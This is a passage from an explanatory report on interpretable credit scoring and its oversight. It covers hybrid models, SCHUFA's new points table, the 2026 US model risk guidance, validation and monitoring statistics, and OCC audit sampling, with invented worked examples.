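Access to credit can help such people. Kanziga and colleagues cite research on M-Shwari, a Kenyan mobile lending service, in which 34% of eligible people took a loan. Access to loans made people about six percentage points less likely to go without essential spending after a fall in income. Fewer than half of adults in Tanzania, Rwanda and Uganda have an account at a financial institution, so a lender that relied on conventional credit files could not assess many applicants.

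This is a strong argument for using new data but a weaker one for using an opaque model. Much of what helps B in the example is the record of rent payments, and a lender could add "rent paid on time for 12 months" to its scorecard as a row. The argument for a complex model is stronger when the data consist of thousands of raw details, such as phone records or individual transactions, that nobody knows how to summarize in a dozen rows.

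Bauer and colleagues also describe the risks lenders accept in exchange for the benefits of complex models, which may react sharply to small changes in the data or the economy. If many banks use similar models, they may all make the same mistakes at once. For applicants with little credit history, the models most likely to detect their strengths are also the hardest to learn from after a refusal.

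### Adding trees to a scorecard

A lender can try to get both benefits with a hybrid. In the design that Kanziga and colleagues tested, a logistic regression first gives each person a probability. Boosted trees then learn to predict the regression's errors, and the hybrid adds part of that prediction as a correction:

hybrid probability = regression probability + weight × predicted error

The weight is largest when the regression predicts a probability of 50%, where its prediction is least certain, and shrinks as the probability approaches 0% or 100%. An auditor can calculate the regression's part by hand and see the size of the correction, but not the reasons for it.

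The researchers measure how much of a result a person can read by dividing the regression probability by the sum of that probability and the size of the correction. They call a result fully interpretable if this ratio is at least 0.9, partly interpretable from 0.7 to 0.9, and driven by machine learning below 0.7. They describe these thresholds as indicative.

The hybrid matched XGBoost in Taiwan and came close in East Africa, but its predictions were fully interpretable for only 6.3% of the people in the Taiwanese test data and 6.4% in the East African data. In Taiwan, 69.5% of this group defaulted, so they are mostly people whom a lender would refuse. This makes the interpretable predictions somewhat useful, because refused applicants are the ones who need reasons. For the other 94%, the trees contributed a noticeable share of the prediction.

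The researchers also found that in East Africa, the share of people in the opaque group was 18 percentage points higher for rural people than for urban people, 32 points higher for those with at most primary education than for those with more, and 22 points higher for Ugandans than for Kenyans. There was essentially no gap between men and women. If the same pattern held among loan applicants, a lender would be giving its weakest explanations to people who already have less access to banks, and overall fairness figures could hide this.

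Much of the size of these gaps may come from the ratio itself. Suppose the trees change two people's probabilities by six percentage points each. Someone with a 60% probability under the regression has a ratio of 60/66, or 0.91, and counts as fully interpretable. Someone at 10% has a ratio of 10/16, or 0.63, and counts as opaque, although the correction is the same size. In the East African data, the probability is that of owning a bank account, so the ratio tends to classify people who are unlikely to have one as opaque. Kanziga and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio favors high probabilities and would change if they predicted the opposite outcome. Lenders would do well to adopt their check, but should calculate the ratio for both outcomes.

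Their figures for the accuracy of the probabilities need similar care. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. In East Africa it fell from 0.158 to 0.085. But they fitted the regression as if both outcomes were equally common, which distorts its probabilities, and then recalibrated the hybrid. Simply recalibrating the regression might have achieved much of the improvement.

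Elena Dumitrescu and co-authors proposed a hybrid in 2022 that is probably easier to audit. As Kanziga and colleagues describe it, the modeler takes useful conditions from small decision trees and adds them to the logistic regression as extra terms. One condition might be "uses more than 60% of the card limit and has no account older than four years". Each condition adds a row to the scorecard, and an auditor can still read the whole table if the lender limits the number of rows.

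### SCHUFA's new score

SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, holds data on about 68 million people. On March 17, 2026, it replaced a consumer score that had used more than 250 characteristics with a scorecard of twelve criteria, according to a consumer lawyer interviewed in *So funktioniert der neue Schufa-Score* (Leitz, 2026). *Schufa stellt Bonitätssystem um* (Cash.Online, 2026) reports that consumer advocates attribute the change to rulings by the EU's Court of Justice.

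SCHUFA says that anyone can add up the points, which give a total between 100 and 999. Jäger (2026), in *Neuerungen bei der Schufa*, lists the range for each criterion. The table applies them to an invented applicant, C, who is 22 and moved to a new city one year and 20 days ago:

| Criterion | Possible points | Applicant C | C's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100–264 | none | 264 |
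| Age of oldest bank contract | 0–69 | 4 years | 23 |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0–81 | no card | 24 |
| Time at current address | 0–94 | 1 year, 20 days | 6 |
| Age of newest revolving credit line | 0–36 | none | 36 |
| Inquiries and new contracts for current accounts and cards, last 12 months | 0–117 | one | 82 |
| Inquiries from outside banking, last 12 months | 0–99 | two | 71 |
| Installment loans taken out, last 12 months | 0–66 | none | 66 |
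| Longest remaining term of an installment loan | 0–61 | no loan | 61 |
| Credit status | 0–19 | never had an installment loan | 9 |
| Mortgage | 0–55 | none | 0 |
| Identity check | 0–38 | done | 38 |
| **Total** | **100–999** | | **680** |

The lowest points add up to exactly 100 and the highest to exactly 999, so the published table appears to be complete. Someone recalculating a score also has to know that SCHUFA allows an extra 30 days before a person moves into the "from one year" band for time at an address, so C is still in the band that starts at seven months. Anyone with an unpaid default gets no score, and the company receives only a notice that a default exists.

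The table also has effects that C might not expect, such as giving 24 points for having no credit card and none for a card less than six months old. If C got a first card and the bank's inquiry came more than 28 days after the earlier one, C would lose 24 points for the card and 38 for the second inquiry, lowering the score to 618. After a year the card would earn 23 points, still one fewer than having no card.

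Age is not a criterion, but several criteria depend on it. SCHUFA gives full points for a bank contract that is at least 20 years old, so someone who signed a first contract at 18 can't get them before 38. C would have scored 88 more points by living at the same address since the age of two. Consumer advocates say that young people who move for work or study have no chance of a good score. According to Jäger, SCHUFA replies that two thirds of people aged 18 to 25 rate as "good" or "excellent". Both sides can use the table to work out how many points a person loses by moving, but they would need default records to settle whether the penalty reflects risk.

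Publishing the points has not ended complaints about transparency. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by vzbv, Germany's federation of consumer organizations, draws on cases from advice centers between March and May. These cases can't show how common the problems are. Several people could not find out why their rating fell when the new score arrived. The drop is hard to explain even though the new score is readable, because it has to be compared with the old score, which was opaque. One man complained that his score was 695 although he had more than €300,000 in liquid funds and no debts. The table explains his case fairly well, since none of the twelve criteria measures savings or income.

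In a complaint close to what an auditor would want to see, a consumer disputed the recorded age of his address. SCHUFA would correct it only if he paid for an official certificate of residence, and did not tell him where the date had come from. The published rule let him identify the input that was lowering his score, but it could not make SCHUFA's records accurate or easy to correct.

The more serious criticism is that the readable score is not the only one. The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and the broadcaster NDR found that since summer 2025 SCHUFA had offered a separately calculated mortgage score that consumers could not see in the app. Hampel and Heck, who write for the newspaper, recall in *Was die Schufa lieber nicht erzählt* that SCHUFA's press release in the spring opened with the words "ein Score" ("one score"). *Bericht* (2026), an agency story on the findings, adds that some large customers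 can also buy aggregated credit information about people.

SCHUFA answered that it had never promised a single score. It confirmed that it sends out the mortgage score about 300 times a week, compared with roughly 300,000 times for the new score. It said it would show the mortgage score in the app once it became relevant to consumers. The low volume supports SCHUFA's position for now, but a mortgage is the largest loan most people ever take out, so even a few hundred opaque scores a week could matter a great deal to the people being scored.

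According to an undated SCHUFA notice, about 25% of the companies that used its older industry scores have switched to the new score, and SCHUFA expects about half to have switched by the end of 2026. Banks generally need their supervisor's approval to change, and the transition lasts until the end of 2028. An auditor who recalculates C's 680 points therefore has to find out whether the bank received that score or an older one. Whether 680 is enough depends on the bank's own cut-off and policy rules, which SCHUFA does not publish.

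## Validating the model before use and monitoring it afterwards

A bank that builds a scorecard, or buys a score such as SCHUFA's, has to check whether it predicts repayment among the bank's own applicants. Validation is an independent assessment of whether a model is sound and performs as intended, and it normally takes place before the bank uses the model to make loans. The bank then monitors the model for as long as the model is in use. Both are part of model risk management, the bank's system for building, validating, monitoring and documenting its models.

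### The US guidance of April 2026

From 2011, US banks organized this work around guidance usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), an April 17 letter to its regional banks, replaced SR 11-7 with joint guidance numbered SR 26-2. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), issued the same day, also withdrew the agency's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models. The new guidance has no substitute for it and does not mention credit scores, cut-offs or overrides.

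The three agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but say it may also be relevant to a smaller bank whose models are widespread and complex. It could therefore become relevant to a small lender that replaces its scorecard with a model made of several hundred decision trees.

In 2011 the regulators defined model risk as the potential for adverse consequences from decisions based on incorrect or misused model outputs. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies now define it as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences, and all their examples are the bank's own losses or errors. The change matters for applicants because when a model wrongly refuses applicant B, B goes without a loan and the bank loses a little interest. A validator who followed only the new definition would have little reason to look for people like B, although the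 fair lending laws still give the bank a reason to do so.

The agencies also say they will not criticize a bank for departing from the guidance. The law firm Davis Polk calls this a deliberate change, because examiners had long treated the 2011 text as law. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* adds that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, had concluded that the old guidance was a rule.

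Supervisors can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an "unsafe or unsound practice". The OCC and the FDIC narrowed the definition of an unsafe or unsound practice in August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Rules to Refocus Bank Supervision on Material Financial Risks*, the practice must now both depart from prudent standards and have caused, or be likely to cause, material financial harm to the bank or a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. A careless validation report would rarely meet that test by itself.

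The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because the agencies consider them too new. In April the agencies promised a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future", but the OCC's (2026) list of the year's bulletins, which runs to November 13, does not include one. On November 4, however, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for these systems, including those that banks use in credit decisions. The framework sets no enforceable standards, and a bank that wants to validate a language model for lending still has to work out most of the method itself.

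### Listing the models and ranking them

Model risk management starts with an inventory of the models a bank uses or is developing. The invented lender's list might contain the approval scorecard, a model that sets interest rates, another that sets card limits and one that picks people for mail offers. The list is more useful if it names each model's inputs, because if the lender discovers that its code reads the wrong account age, it can see which other models use the same field. The agencies want banks to consider aggregate risk, which arises when models share data, assumptions or methods and may fail together.

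The bank then ranks the models by materiality, which combines exposure, such as the size of the loan portfolio that depends on the model, with the importance of the model's purpose. For an immaterial model, the bank may do little more than list it and watch for signs that it is performing badly or becoming material. Inherent risk is separate from materiality and rises with the model's complexity, the number of its assumptions and the weakness of its data.

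The approval scorecard is highly material, even though it is simple. A complex tree model for a small loan product aimed at recent immigrants could be immaterial because so little of the bank's money depends on it. The bank might then never examine the model's design, even though it uses the model to decide whether those applicants get credit.

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, takes a broader approach in its supervisory statement SS1/23. Since May 2024, the statement has applied to banks permitted to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The authority asks these banks to consider extending their controls to complex decision rules that materially affect the business, even if the rules are not models. A long chain of policy rules could qualify, but a simple minimum income requirement probably would not. US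 agencies leave both outside their definition of a model.

SS1/23 also allows a bank to count poor interpretability toward a model's complexity rating, which can move the model to a higher tier with more intensive validation. The US agencies treat complexity as a source of risk too, but do not mention interpretability when they discuss how to rank models.

### Questioning the design of a readable model

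Effective challenge, the independent criticism that the agencies want, depends partly on how many people can take part. A loan officer with no statistical training can read a table of points and object to a row. If the model consists of several hundred decision trees, the same officer can only object to individual results, and the bank has to rely on a few specialists for everything else.

A validator can begin by rebuilding the scorecard from its development sample. This means dividing each variable into the documented bands, fitting the regression and comparing the resulting points with the lender's. A difference might come from a typing error, a later version of the data or a step the modelers forgot to document. If all the points match, the documents describe the model correctly, but the model may still be unreasonable.

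The validator next checks the direction and size of each effect. Suppose the invented lender's modelers want to update the points for missed payments, using 1,000 good and 1,000 bad accounts from recent years. With the same coefficient and scale as in the earlier card-use example, they get this result:

| Missed payments in the last 24 months | Good accounts | Bad accounts | Weight of evidence | Points after adding 25 |
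|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 500 | 0.47 | 36 |
| One or two | 150 | 450 | −1.10 | 0 |
| Three or more | 50 | 50 | 0 | 25 |

Someone who has missed three payments would get 25 more points than someone who has missed one. With this many accounts, random variation could change that gap by about ten points in either direction, so the gap is too large to be due to chance, and the validator has to look for a cause.

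Under the lender's credit policy, underwriters reviewed every applicant with three or more missed payments and approved only those with a convincing explanation, such as a hospital stay. Those borrowers repaid fairly well because the underwriters had selected them carefully. If the software now gave 25 points to all applicants with three or more missed payments, many people whom the underwriters would have refused would get loans.

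Testing the model on loans the modelers had set aside would not reveal this mistake, since underwriters had selected those borrowers too. Later loans would have the same problem for as long as the underwriters continued their reviews. The validator finds the mistake by reading the table and knowing how the lender used to make decisions. The modelers could then set the points for that band by judgment, or keep the underwriters' review as a policy rule.

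Boosted trees fitted to the same accounts would probably learn the same false relationship, perhaps only for applicants with low card use and an old account. A validator could detect it by varying the number of missed payments in test cases, and the modelers could have prevented it by requiring that more missed payments never raise a score. But both methods require someone to think of missed payments first, whereas anyone who reads that row of the scorecard can see the strange result.

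The size of an effect can be wrong even when its direction is right. Under the lender's existing scorecard, an applicant whose debt payments rise from 39% to 41% of income loses 25 points, as much as one who misses a first payment. The validator can ask how many accounts support the lowest debt band and whether the modelers believe the two changes are equally serious.

The US agencies do not require this kind of reading. They write that evaluating a model's theory may be important for some models, but that interpretability measures or benchmarking against other models "may be more practical" for others. A bank can therefore finish assessing an opaque model's design even if nobody can state the model's rule. The agencies mention interpretability measures only as an example of what the bank might use.

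Benchmarking helps find applicants whom two models treat very differently, but agreement between the models is weaker evidence than it looks, because both can make the same mistake. A neural network fitted to the lender's accounts, for example, might wrongly favor people with three missed payments, just as the trees do.

European supervisors put more pressure on banks to justify complexity. *Audit Program on Artificial Intelligence (AI)-driven Credit Risk Models* (De Palma, Di Maria and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the European Banking Authority's recommendations for models that use machine learning to calculate capital requirements. Banks should avoid unnecessary complexity, analyze how each input relates to the output, and make sure senior managers have a good understanding of what drives the results. The European Central Bank added a section on machine learning to its guide to internal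 models in July 2025. It also expects a complex model to be explainable and to perform well enough to justify its complexity.

These expectations for capital models also affect lending decisions. De Palma and colleagues, who work at the Italian bank UniCredit, point out that EU rules require a bank to use the estimates from its capital models when approving credit. A separate machine-learning model that only helps to choose borrowers may get less attention. De Palma and colleagues write that validation teams have so far concentrated on the models that regulators require them to check.

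### Comparing predictions with outcomes

Outcomes analysis compares a model's predictions with what borrowers actually did. Before launch, validators can use loans that the modelers left out of the development sample (an out-of-sample test) or loans from a different period (an out-of-time test). After launch, they can use the lender's own new loans. Suppose the invented lender approved 1,500 loans two years ago, before anyone changed the scorecard:

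| Score | Loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120–139 | 400 | 40 (10%) | 60 (15%) |
| 140–159 | 600 | 36 (6%) | 54 (9%) |
| 160–200 | 500 | 10 (2%) | 15 (3%) |
| **Total** | **1,500** | **86** | **129** |

If the predictions were right and defaults were independent of one another, chance would rarely move the total by more than about 18, so the excess of 43 needs an explanation. The default rate is one and a half times the prediction in every band, and borrowers with higher scores still default less. The scorecard ranks people as well as the lender expected, but the lender's estimate of the overall risk is too low, perhaps because unemployment has risen.

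The lender can correct its predicted probabilities without changing the points. If it wants no score band with a default rate above 10%, it can also raise the cut-off to 140, and Applicant A, with 120 points, would then no longer get a loan. The lender can make both decisions without reading the model.

The same total of 129 defaults could hide a more awkward problem. If the three bands had 40, 72 and 17 defaults, the middle band's default rate would be 12%, higher than the lowest band's 10%. The model is probably giving borrowers too many points for some fact. The validator can group the middle band's borrowers by each fact in turn and look for the group with the excess defaults. This works for any model whose inputs the bank has stored. The modelers can then correct one row of a scorecard and work out exactly who gains or loses, whereas they would usually have to retrain a model that uses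 trees, which could change every applicant's score.

Outcomes analysis has two limitations that better statistics cannot fully overcome. Defaults take time to appear, so a lender that counts them over two years has to wait two years for a complete result. The lender also doesn't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid. If the scorecard is too harsh on people with short credit histories, the evidence would be that people like B repaid their loans, but B never got a loan. The agencies suggest that when a bank has to use a model before validation is complete, it can limit the model's use or monitor it more closely.

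### Monitoring before the outcomes are known

A lender can see much sooner whether its applicants have changed. The usual measure is the population stability index, which compares the share of applicants in each score band with the share that the lender expected from the development sample:

index = sum over all bands of (observed share − expected share) × ln(observed share / expected share)

For the invented lender, the calculation might look like this:

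| Score | Expected share | Observed share | Difference | ln(observed / expected) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 120 | 20% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| 120–159 | 50% | 45% | −0.05 | −0.105 | 0.005 |
| 160–200 | 30% | 25% | −0.05 | −0.182 | 0.009 |
| **Total** | | | | | **0.055** |

The US agencies do not prescribe a threshold, but by a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.10 means the population is stable, and one above 0.25 means it has changed a great deal. The lender's report would therefore show 0.055 as normal, although the share of applicants below the cut-off has risen by half. If 1,000 people apply each month, the lender is turning away 100 more than it expected.

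The index also does not show the direction of the change. If the expected shares had been 30%, 45% and 25%, and the observed shares 20%, 50% and 30%, the result would still be 0.055, but the applicants would have become better. The index does not measure movement within a band either. Everyone in the middle band could fall from 159 points to 120 without changing it.

A small group of applicants can suffer badly while the index stays low. Suppose that a tenth of all applicants are under 25, that they all used to score in the middle band, and that a data fault drops them all below the cut-off. The share of applicants below the cut-off would rise from 20% to 30%, the middle band's share would fall from 50% to 40%, and the top band's would stay at 30%. The index would be 0.063, well below the alert level, even though the lender would be refusing every applicant under 25. To catch this, the lender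 would have to calculate the index separately for each group it cares about, but some groups may have too few applicants to give a reliable figure.

The 0.10 rule of thumb ignores the number of applications. With 1,000 applications, chance would almost never produce a value as high as 0.055. With 50 applications and three bands, chance would push the index above 0.10 about one month in twelve. A large lender that waits for 0.10 may therefore miss real changes, and a small lender may end up investigating random variation.

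The index does not measure repayment. If a large local employer closes, borrowers in every band may default more often while the mix of scores stays the same, leaving the index close to zero. Conversely, a successful advertising campaign could bring in many low scorers and push the index above 0.10, even though the scorecard still predicts their repayment well.

An unusual value is a reason to investigate, and a readable model makes the investigation easier. Suppose the lender's average score has fallen by seven points. Each score is the sum of points for four facts, so the lender can calculate exactly how much each fact contributed to the fall. It might find that six of the seven points came from account age and one from card use. It would then check whether applicants really have newer accounts or the code has started reading the wrong date.

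With a tree-based model, the lender could still see that recorded account ages had fallen, because it can compare the inputs without reading the model. It could not say exactly how much of the drop in scores came from account age, because that effect depends on the applicants' other inputs. Explanation tools can divide the drop among the inputs, but different methods may give different results.

### When the vendor keeps the rule secret

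If the lender buys its score, the validator can't examine the points behind it and usually has no development data with which to rebuild the model. The agencies still expect the bank to learn about the product's design, development data and performance, and they allow an outside party to validate it. The validator can start by asking the vendor which borrowers it used, from which years, and what it counted as a default. A score developed on credit-card customers during a boom may do poorly on car loans in a recession.

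The most valuable evidence is the bank's own lending record. Suppose the vendor predicts a 5% default rate at a certain score, but 36 of the bank's 400 borrowers with that score have defaulted, rather than the expected 20. The validator splits the borrowers by the facts in their credit files and finds that 40 had missed three or more payments before they applied. Of those 40, 18 defaulted, or 45%. Among the other 360, the default rate was 5%, as the vendor predicted.

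The bank can now have an underwriter review applicants with three or more missed payments, whatever their score. The agencies call such a correction an overlay or adjustment, and they expect a bank that customizes a vendor's model to document and justify the changes. The bank may never learn why the vendor's model scores this group so favorably. It discovered the problem only after lending the money, and only because the validator tried grouping borrowers by missed payments. A validator who could see how the vendor's model assigns points might have found the error before the first loan.

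A vendor may change its model during the contract. If the vendor accepts stored test cases, the bank can submit the same cases every month and ask about any score that changes. If the vendor scores only live credit files, the bank can't easily tell whether a score changed because of a new model version or new information about the customer. The contract should therefore require the vendor to give notice of changes to the model.

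### Documentation and internal audit

In 2011 the regulators wanted documentation detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it operates, its limitations and its main assumptions. The 2026 guidance omits that standard. The regulators now say that adequate documentation supports model risk management, for example by helping a bank to keep operating and to track recommendations and exceptions. They also no longer expect a bank to review each model at least once a year, and the timing now depends on the model and its use.

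For a scorecard, the weaker wording may make little difference, because a newcomer can learn most of what the model does from the table of points. An opaque model needs fuller documentation. Without a record of the modelers' choices, the alternatives they rejected and the cases in which the model performs poorly, a later validator would have little besides the software and its results.

Internal audit then checks whether this work was done, and done well. Under De Palma and colleagues' approach, if the validation team has assessed a machine-learning model, auditors can challenge the most important parts of that assessment or rely on its results. Otherwise, they may examine the whole model in depth, including its data, design, performance, fairness and daily use.

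Their proposed tests include whether a complex model outperforms simpler ones by enough to justify its complexity, and whether the model gives the same results in daily operation as in development. They also recommend that auditors work in the same computing environment as the developers, so that differences between software versions do not interfere with the tests. This makes results easier to reproduce, but it also reproduces any mistakes in the developers' data preparation code, such as the faulty account age. The auditors therefore still need some cases that they have worked out themselves from the original credit files.

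Auditors also follow up on the validators' findings. De Palma and colleagues want them to check that each finding's severity rating fits the problem, that the bank has set a deadline for fixing it, and that someone is tracking the fix. If the validators objected to the 25 points for three or more missed payments, an auditor can check whether that number has changed in the current scorecard, then work through a few applications to make sure the software uses the new one.

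## Sampling decisions and working them out again

An auditor who recalculates a few scores can find mistakes in those files, but needs a careful method to draw conclusions about the rest. The OCC's *Sampling Methodologies* (2020) sets out such a method for bank examiners, and internal auditors can follow the same steps. Suppose the invented lender, with its four-fact scorecard and cut-off of 120, decided 40,000 applications last year, and its audit team wants to know whether the decisions were right.

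### Defining the population and the exceptions

The population is all the decisions the auditor wants to draw a conclusion about. The conclusion holds only for the period the auditor chose. If the lender changed its cut-off in March, the auditor can split the year into two populations and sample each, or keep one population and check each file against the cut-off that applied on the date of the decision.

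A list of loans leaves out everyone the lender refused. To test overrides, for example, the OCC suggests a random sample of new loans that scored below the cut-off. If an officer approved B with 110 points and refused A with 120, this sample could include B but not A, because A never got a loan. An auditor who wants to check high-side overrides has to sample refusals too. The invented lender's 40,000 applications include both approvals and refusals.

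The auditor also has to decide what counts as an exception. Suppose an applicant who should have scored 180 got 155. The lender correctly approved the loan, so an auditor who counts only wrong decisions would pass the file. But the same fault would turn a score of 130 into 105, and the lender would wrongly refuse that applicant. Counting every wrong score as an exception gives the auditor a better chance of noticing the fault.

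### Choosing files by judgment or at random

In judgmental sampling, auditors pick the files that seem most likely to contain problems. This finds problems efficiently but can't show how common they are. In one of the OCC's examples, a bank is still recording interest as income on 100 troubled business loans. Examiners review 24 and find that the bank should have stopped on five, or 21%. But the examiners had deliberately included the four loans that had looked riskiest, and all four were among the five. Only one of the other 20 had the same problem. The OCC therefore forbids its examiners to estimate a rate for the population from a judgmental sample.

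To estimate a rate, the auditor needs a random sample, in which every decision has the same chance of selection. Auditors usually number the applications and have a spreadsheet generate random row numbers. The OCC tells examiners to save the numbers as a PDF immediately, because the spreadsheet generates new ones every time someone opens it. They should also check for duplicates. The OCC's illustration of 64 random numbers contains 898 and 1,819 twice each, so it would select only 62 files.

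If the lender takes applications online, in branches and through car dealers, the auditor can draw from each channel in proportion to its size, though the result still describes all the channels combined. In another OCC example, examiners draw 18, eight and five loans from three channels and find two exceptions, both among the five. Five loans are too few to calculate an exception rate for that channel, but the examiners can draw a new sample from that channel alone.

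### How many files to draw

Before drawing the sample, the auditor chooses two numbers. The tolerance rate, p, is the exception rate the auditor hopes to show the lender does not exceed. The confidence level, C, determines how small the risk of a falsely reassuring sample must be. The OCC does not let examiners change either number after they select the files, because they could then pick whichever tolerance the results met.

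If a share p of all decisions are exceptions, a randomly chosen file is clean with probability 1 − p, and n files are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor wants this to be no more than 1 − C, which gives the OCC's formula:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For 95% confidence and a 5% tolerance, n is 58.4, so the auditor draws 59 files. For a 1% tolerance, the number is 299. The OCC also publishes an upper bound for samples that do contain exceptions:

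| Tolerance rate | Files needed for 95% confidence | Upper bound with no exceptions | With one | With two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 10% | 15.34% | 20.16% |
| 5% | 59 | 5% | 7.79% | 10.29% |
| 3% | 99 | 3% | 4.70% | 6.22% |
| 1% | 299 | 1% | 1.58% | 2.09% |

The formula does not include the size of the population. When 5% of decisions are exceptions, each randomly chosen file has a 5% chance of being one, whether the lender made 40,000 decisions or 4 million. Population size matters only when the sample is a large part of the population, because each clean file the auditor removes then makes each remaining file noticeably more likely to be an exception. With 400 decisions, 55 files would be enough instead of 59. The OCC ignores this small difference and uses the formula for any population of about 100 or more.

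An auditor who finds one exception in 59 files has a sample rate of 1.7%, but can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is no higher than 7.79%. If the true rate were 7.79%, a sample of 59 would still contain at most one exception 5% of the time. The auditor therefore hasn't shown that the true rate is below 5%.

The auditor hasn't shown that the rate is above 5% either. A lender with a true exception rate of 1% would have at least one exception in 59 files about 45% of the time. A lender that fails this test may still have a low exception rate, so the auditor has to look at what the exception was.

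### Recalculating the decisions and tracing the causes

For each file, the auditor applies the written rule in force on the date of the decision to the original bureau report and application, because rerunning the lender's software would repeat any fault in it. It helps to do this before looking at the lender's result, so that knowing the result doesn't influence how the auditor reads an unclear entry.

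Suppose the auditor gives an applicant 130 points and the lender's record shows 105. On this scorecard, a single mistake can lower the score by exactly 25 points in only two ways, either by counting a missed payment for someone who has none or by putting someone in the highest debt band instead of the middle one. This applicant's debt payments are exactly 40% of income, which belongs in the middle band (20–40%). The auditor checks the program and finds that the programmer wrote "less than 40" where the scorecard has "40 or less".

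The OCC wants examiners to look for such causes even when exceptions seem minor and isolated, because several of them may come from the same weakness. If examiners find signs of a systemic problem early, they can show the exceptions to the bank's managers and let them check the facts. If the managers confirm the problem, the examiners may stop sampling, but they can't then estimate an exception rate from the files they have finished. The bank, rather than the examiner, has to find out how far the problem extends. If the problem may have harmed consumers, examiners should consider whether the bank needs to review its earlier decisions.

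If an auditor wants more files, the OCC requires a new sample instead of a few files added to the old one. It refers examiners to its economists if the new sample is to support a rate.

### A fault that affects one applicant in 200

Suppose the lender rounds debt payments to whole percentages of income, and 200 of the 40,000 applicants (0.5%) have payments of exactly 40%. The faulty program gives each of them 5 points instead of 30. The lender wrongly refused 50 of them, who should have scored between 120 and 144. The other 150 also got the wrong score, but the decision was still right.

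A random sample of 59 files contains none of the 200 with probability 0.995⁵⁹, or about 0.74. For a sample of 299, the probability is 0.22. The auditor would need 598 files to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the auditor counted only wrong decisions, they would miss all 50 about 69% of the time with a sample of 299, and would need almost 2,400 files for the same 95% chance.

After 59 clean files, the sampling formula leads the auditor to conclude, correctly, that fewer than 5% of scores are wrong. But that would not reassure the 50 people refused by mistake, or a lender that has to explain the refusals. The OCC acknowledges that examiners can't rule out exceptions altogether unless they test the whole population.

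A written scorecard makes it feasible to test the whole population. Someone who has not seen the lender's code writes a short second program from the table of points and runs it on the source data for all 40,000 applicants. The two programs' scores differ in 200 cases, always by 25 points and always at a debt ratio of 40%. The lender then has a list of the 50 people to contact and knows there are no other cases of this fault.

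The second program can't find errors in the input data. If a clerk mistyped an applicant's income and both programs read the typed figure, both will produce the same wrong score. The auditor still has to compare the stored data with pay slips and bureau reports, and read the notes on overrides. Random sampling of files suits this work well, and the auditor has more time for it when a program does the arithmetic.

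### Testing each branch of the rule

Sampling works best for the kind of mistakes clerks make. A clerk who adds up points by hand will occasionally misread a row, and this could happen with any applicant's file. If 2% of the files in a random sample contain such mistakes, about 2% of the rest probably do too, and training or a second check might reduce that rate.

A branch is the part of a rule that applies to people who meet certain conditions, and software makes the same mistake every time it follows the same branch. The invented lender's program is wrong for every applicant at 40% and right for everyone else. An auditor could find the fault by checking one file at 40%, but not by checking a thousand files at other percentages. Random files also come mostly from the common branches, so the auditor keeps testing the same few parts of the program.

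An auditor who has the scorecard can make up applicants to test each branch. Every fact has three bands and therefore two boundaries, so four values are enough to test both sides of both boundaries. Four invented applicants can cover them all:

| Missed payments | Card use | Oldest account | Debt payments | Correct score | Program's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 10 years | 19% | 200 | 200 |
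| 1 | 30% | 9 years | 20% | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | 70% | 3 years | 40% | 120 | **95** |
| 3 | 71% | 2 years | 41% | 25 | 25 |

These four cases reveal a fault that 299 random files would miss more than a fifth of the time. The boundary values are essential, because an auditor who tested the middle debt band with a ratio of 30% would have found nothing wrong. Two faults could still cancel out within one test applicant, or the program might treat some combination of facts differently. To guard against both problems, the auditor can run all 256 combinations of the sixteen values, which takes a computer a few seconds.

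This works only for branches the auditor knows about. If the program secretly uses a cut-off of 105 for car dealers' customers, test applications submitted online will never reveal it. The auditor could find it by reading the program's settings or by drawing files at random. If 3% of all applicants came through dealers and scored between 105 and 119, a random sample of 59 files would include at least one of them about 83% of the time. Random files are a useful addition to branch tests because they can lead the auditor to a common branch that nobody documented.

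A model made of 300 trees, each four questions deep, has up to 4,800 end points. With enough computing time, an auditor could probably construct applicants who reach nearly all of them. This would produce thousands of scores, but the auditor would have no table from which to work out what any of them should have been.

### Underwriting a mortgage again

US mortgage lenders routinely redo decisions that depend on software they can't read. Many sell their loans to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, which package them for investors. Freddie Mac requires sellers to run quality control independently of the staff who make the loans, and to verify the data again, underwrite loans again, or both.

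Fannie Mae's *Lender Post-Closing Quality Control Review of Approval Conditions* (2026) explains how to recheck loans assessed by Desktop Underwriter, the company's automated underwriting software. The reviewer compares the data the lender entered with the source documents. If the differences exceed the tolerances, the lender has to resubmit the loan to the software with the correct data. If that isn't possible, someone has to assess the loan by hand under Fannie Mae's manual underwriting requirements. If the loan turns out to have been ineligible, the lender must report it to Fannie Mae.

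With an opaque model, re-performance means checking the inputs independently and rerunning the same software with any corrections. Suppose a borrower's real income is $4,800 a month instead of the $5,200 in the file. The reviewer can find out whether the software would still recommend approval at $4,800. That is valuable, since a wrong income can easily turn a sound loan into a bad one, but it does not test whether the software treats an income of $4,800 sensibly. The manual assessment involves independent reasoning but applies different requirements, so a disagreement with the software wouldn't show that either was wrong.

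The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), the part of the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) that insures mortgages, also concentrates on inputs. HUD's *Standard* (2015), a section of the FHA handbook, requires reviewers to validate all the data that lenders submit to the automated underwriting system and to FHA's TOTAL scorecard.

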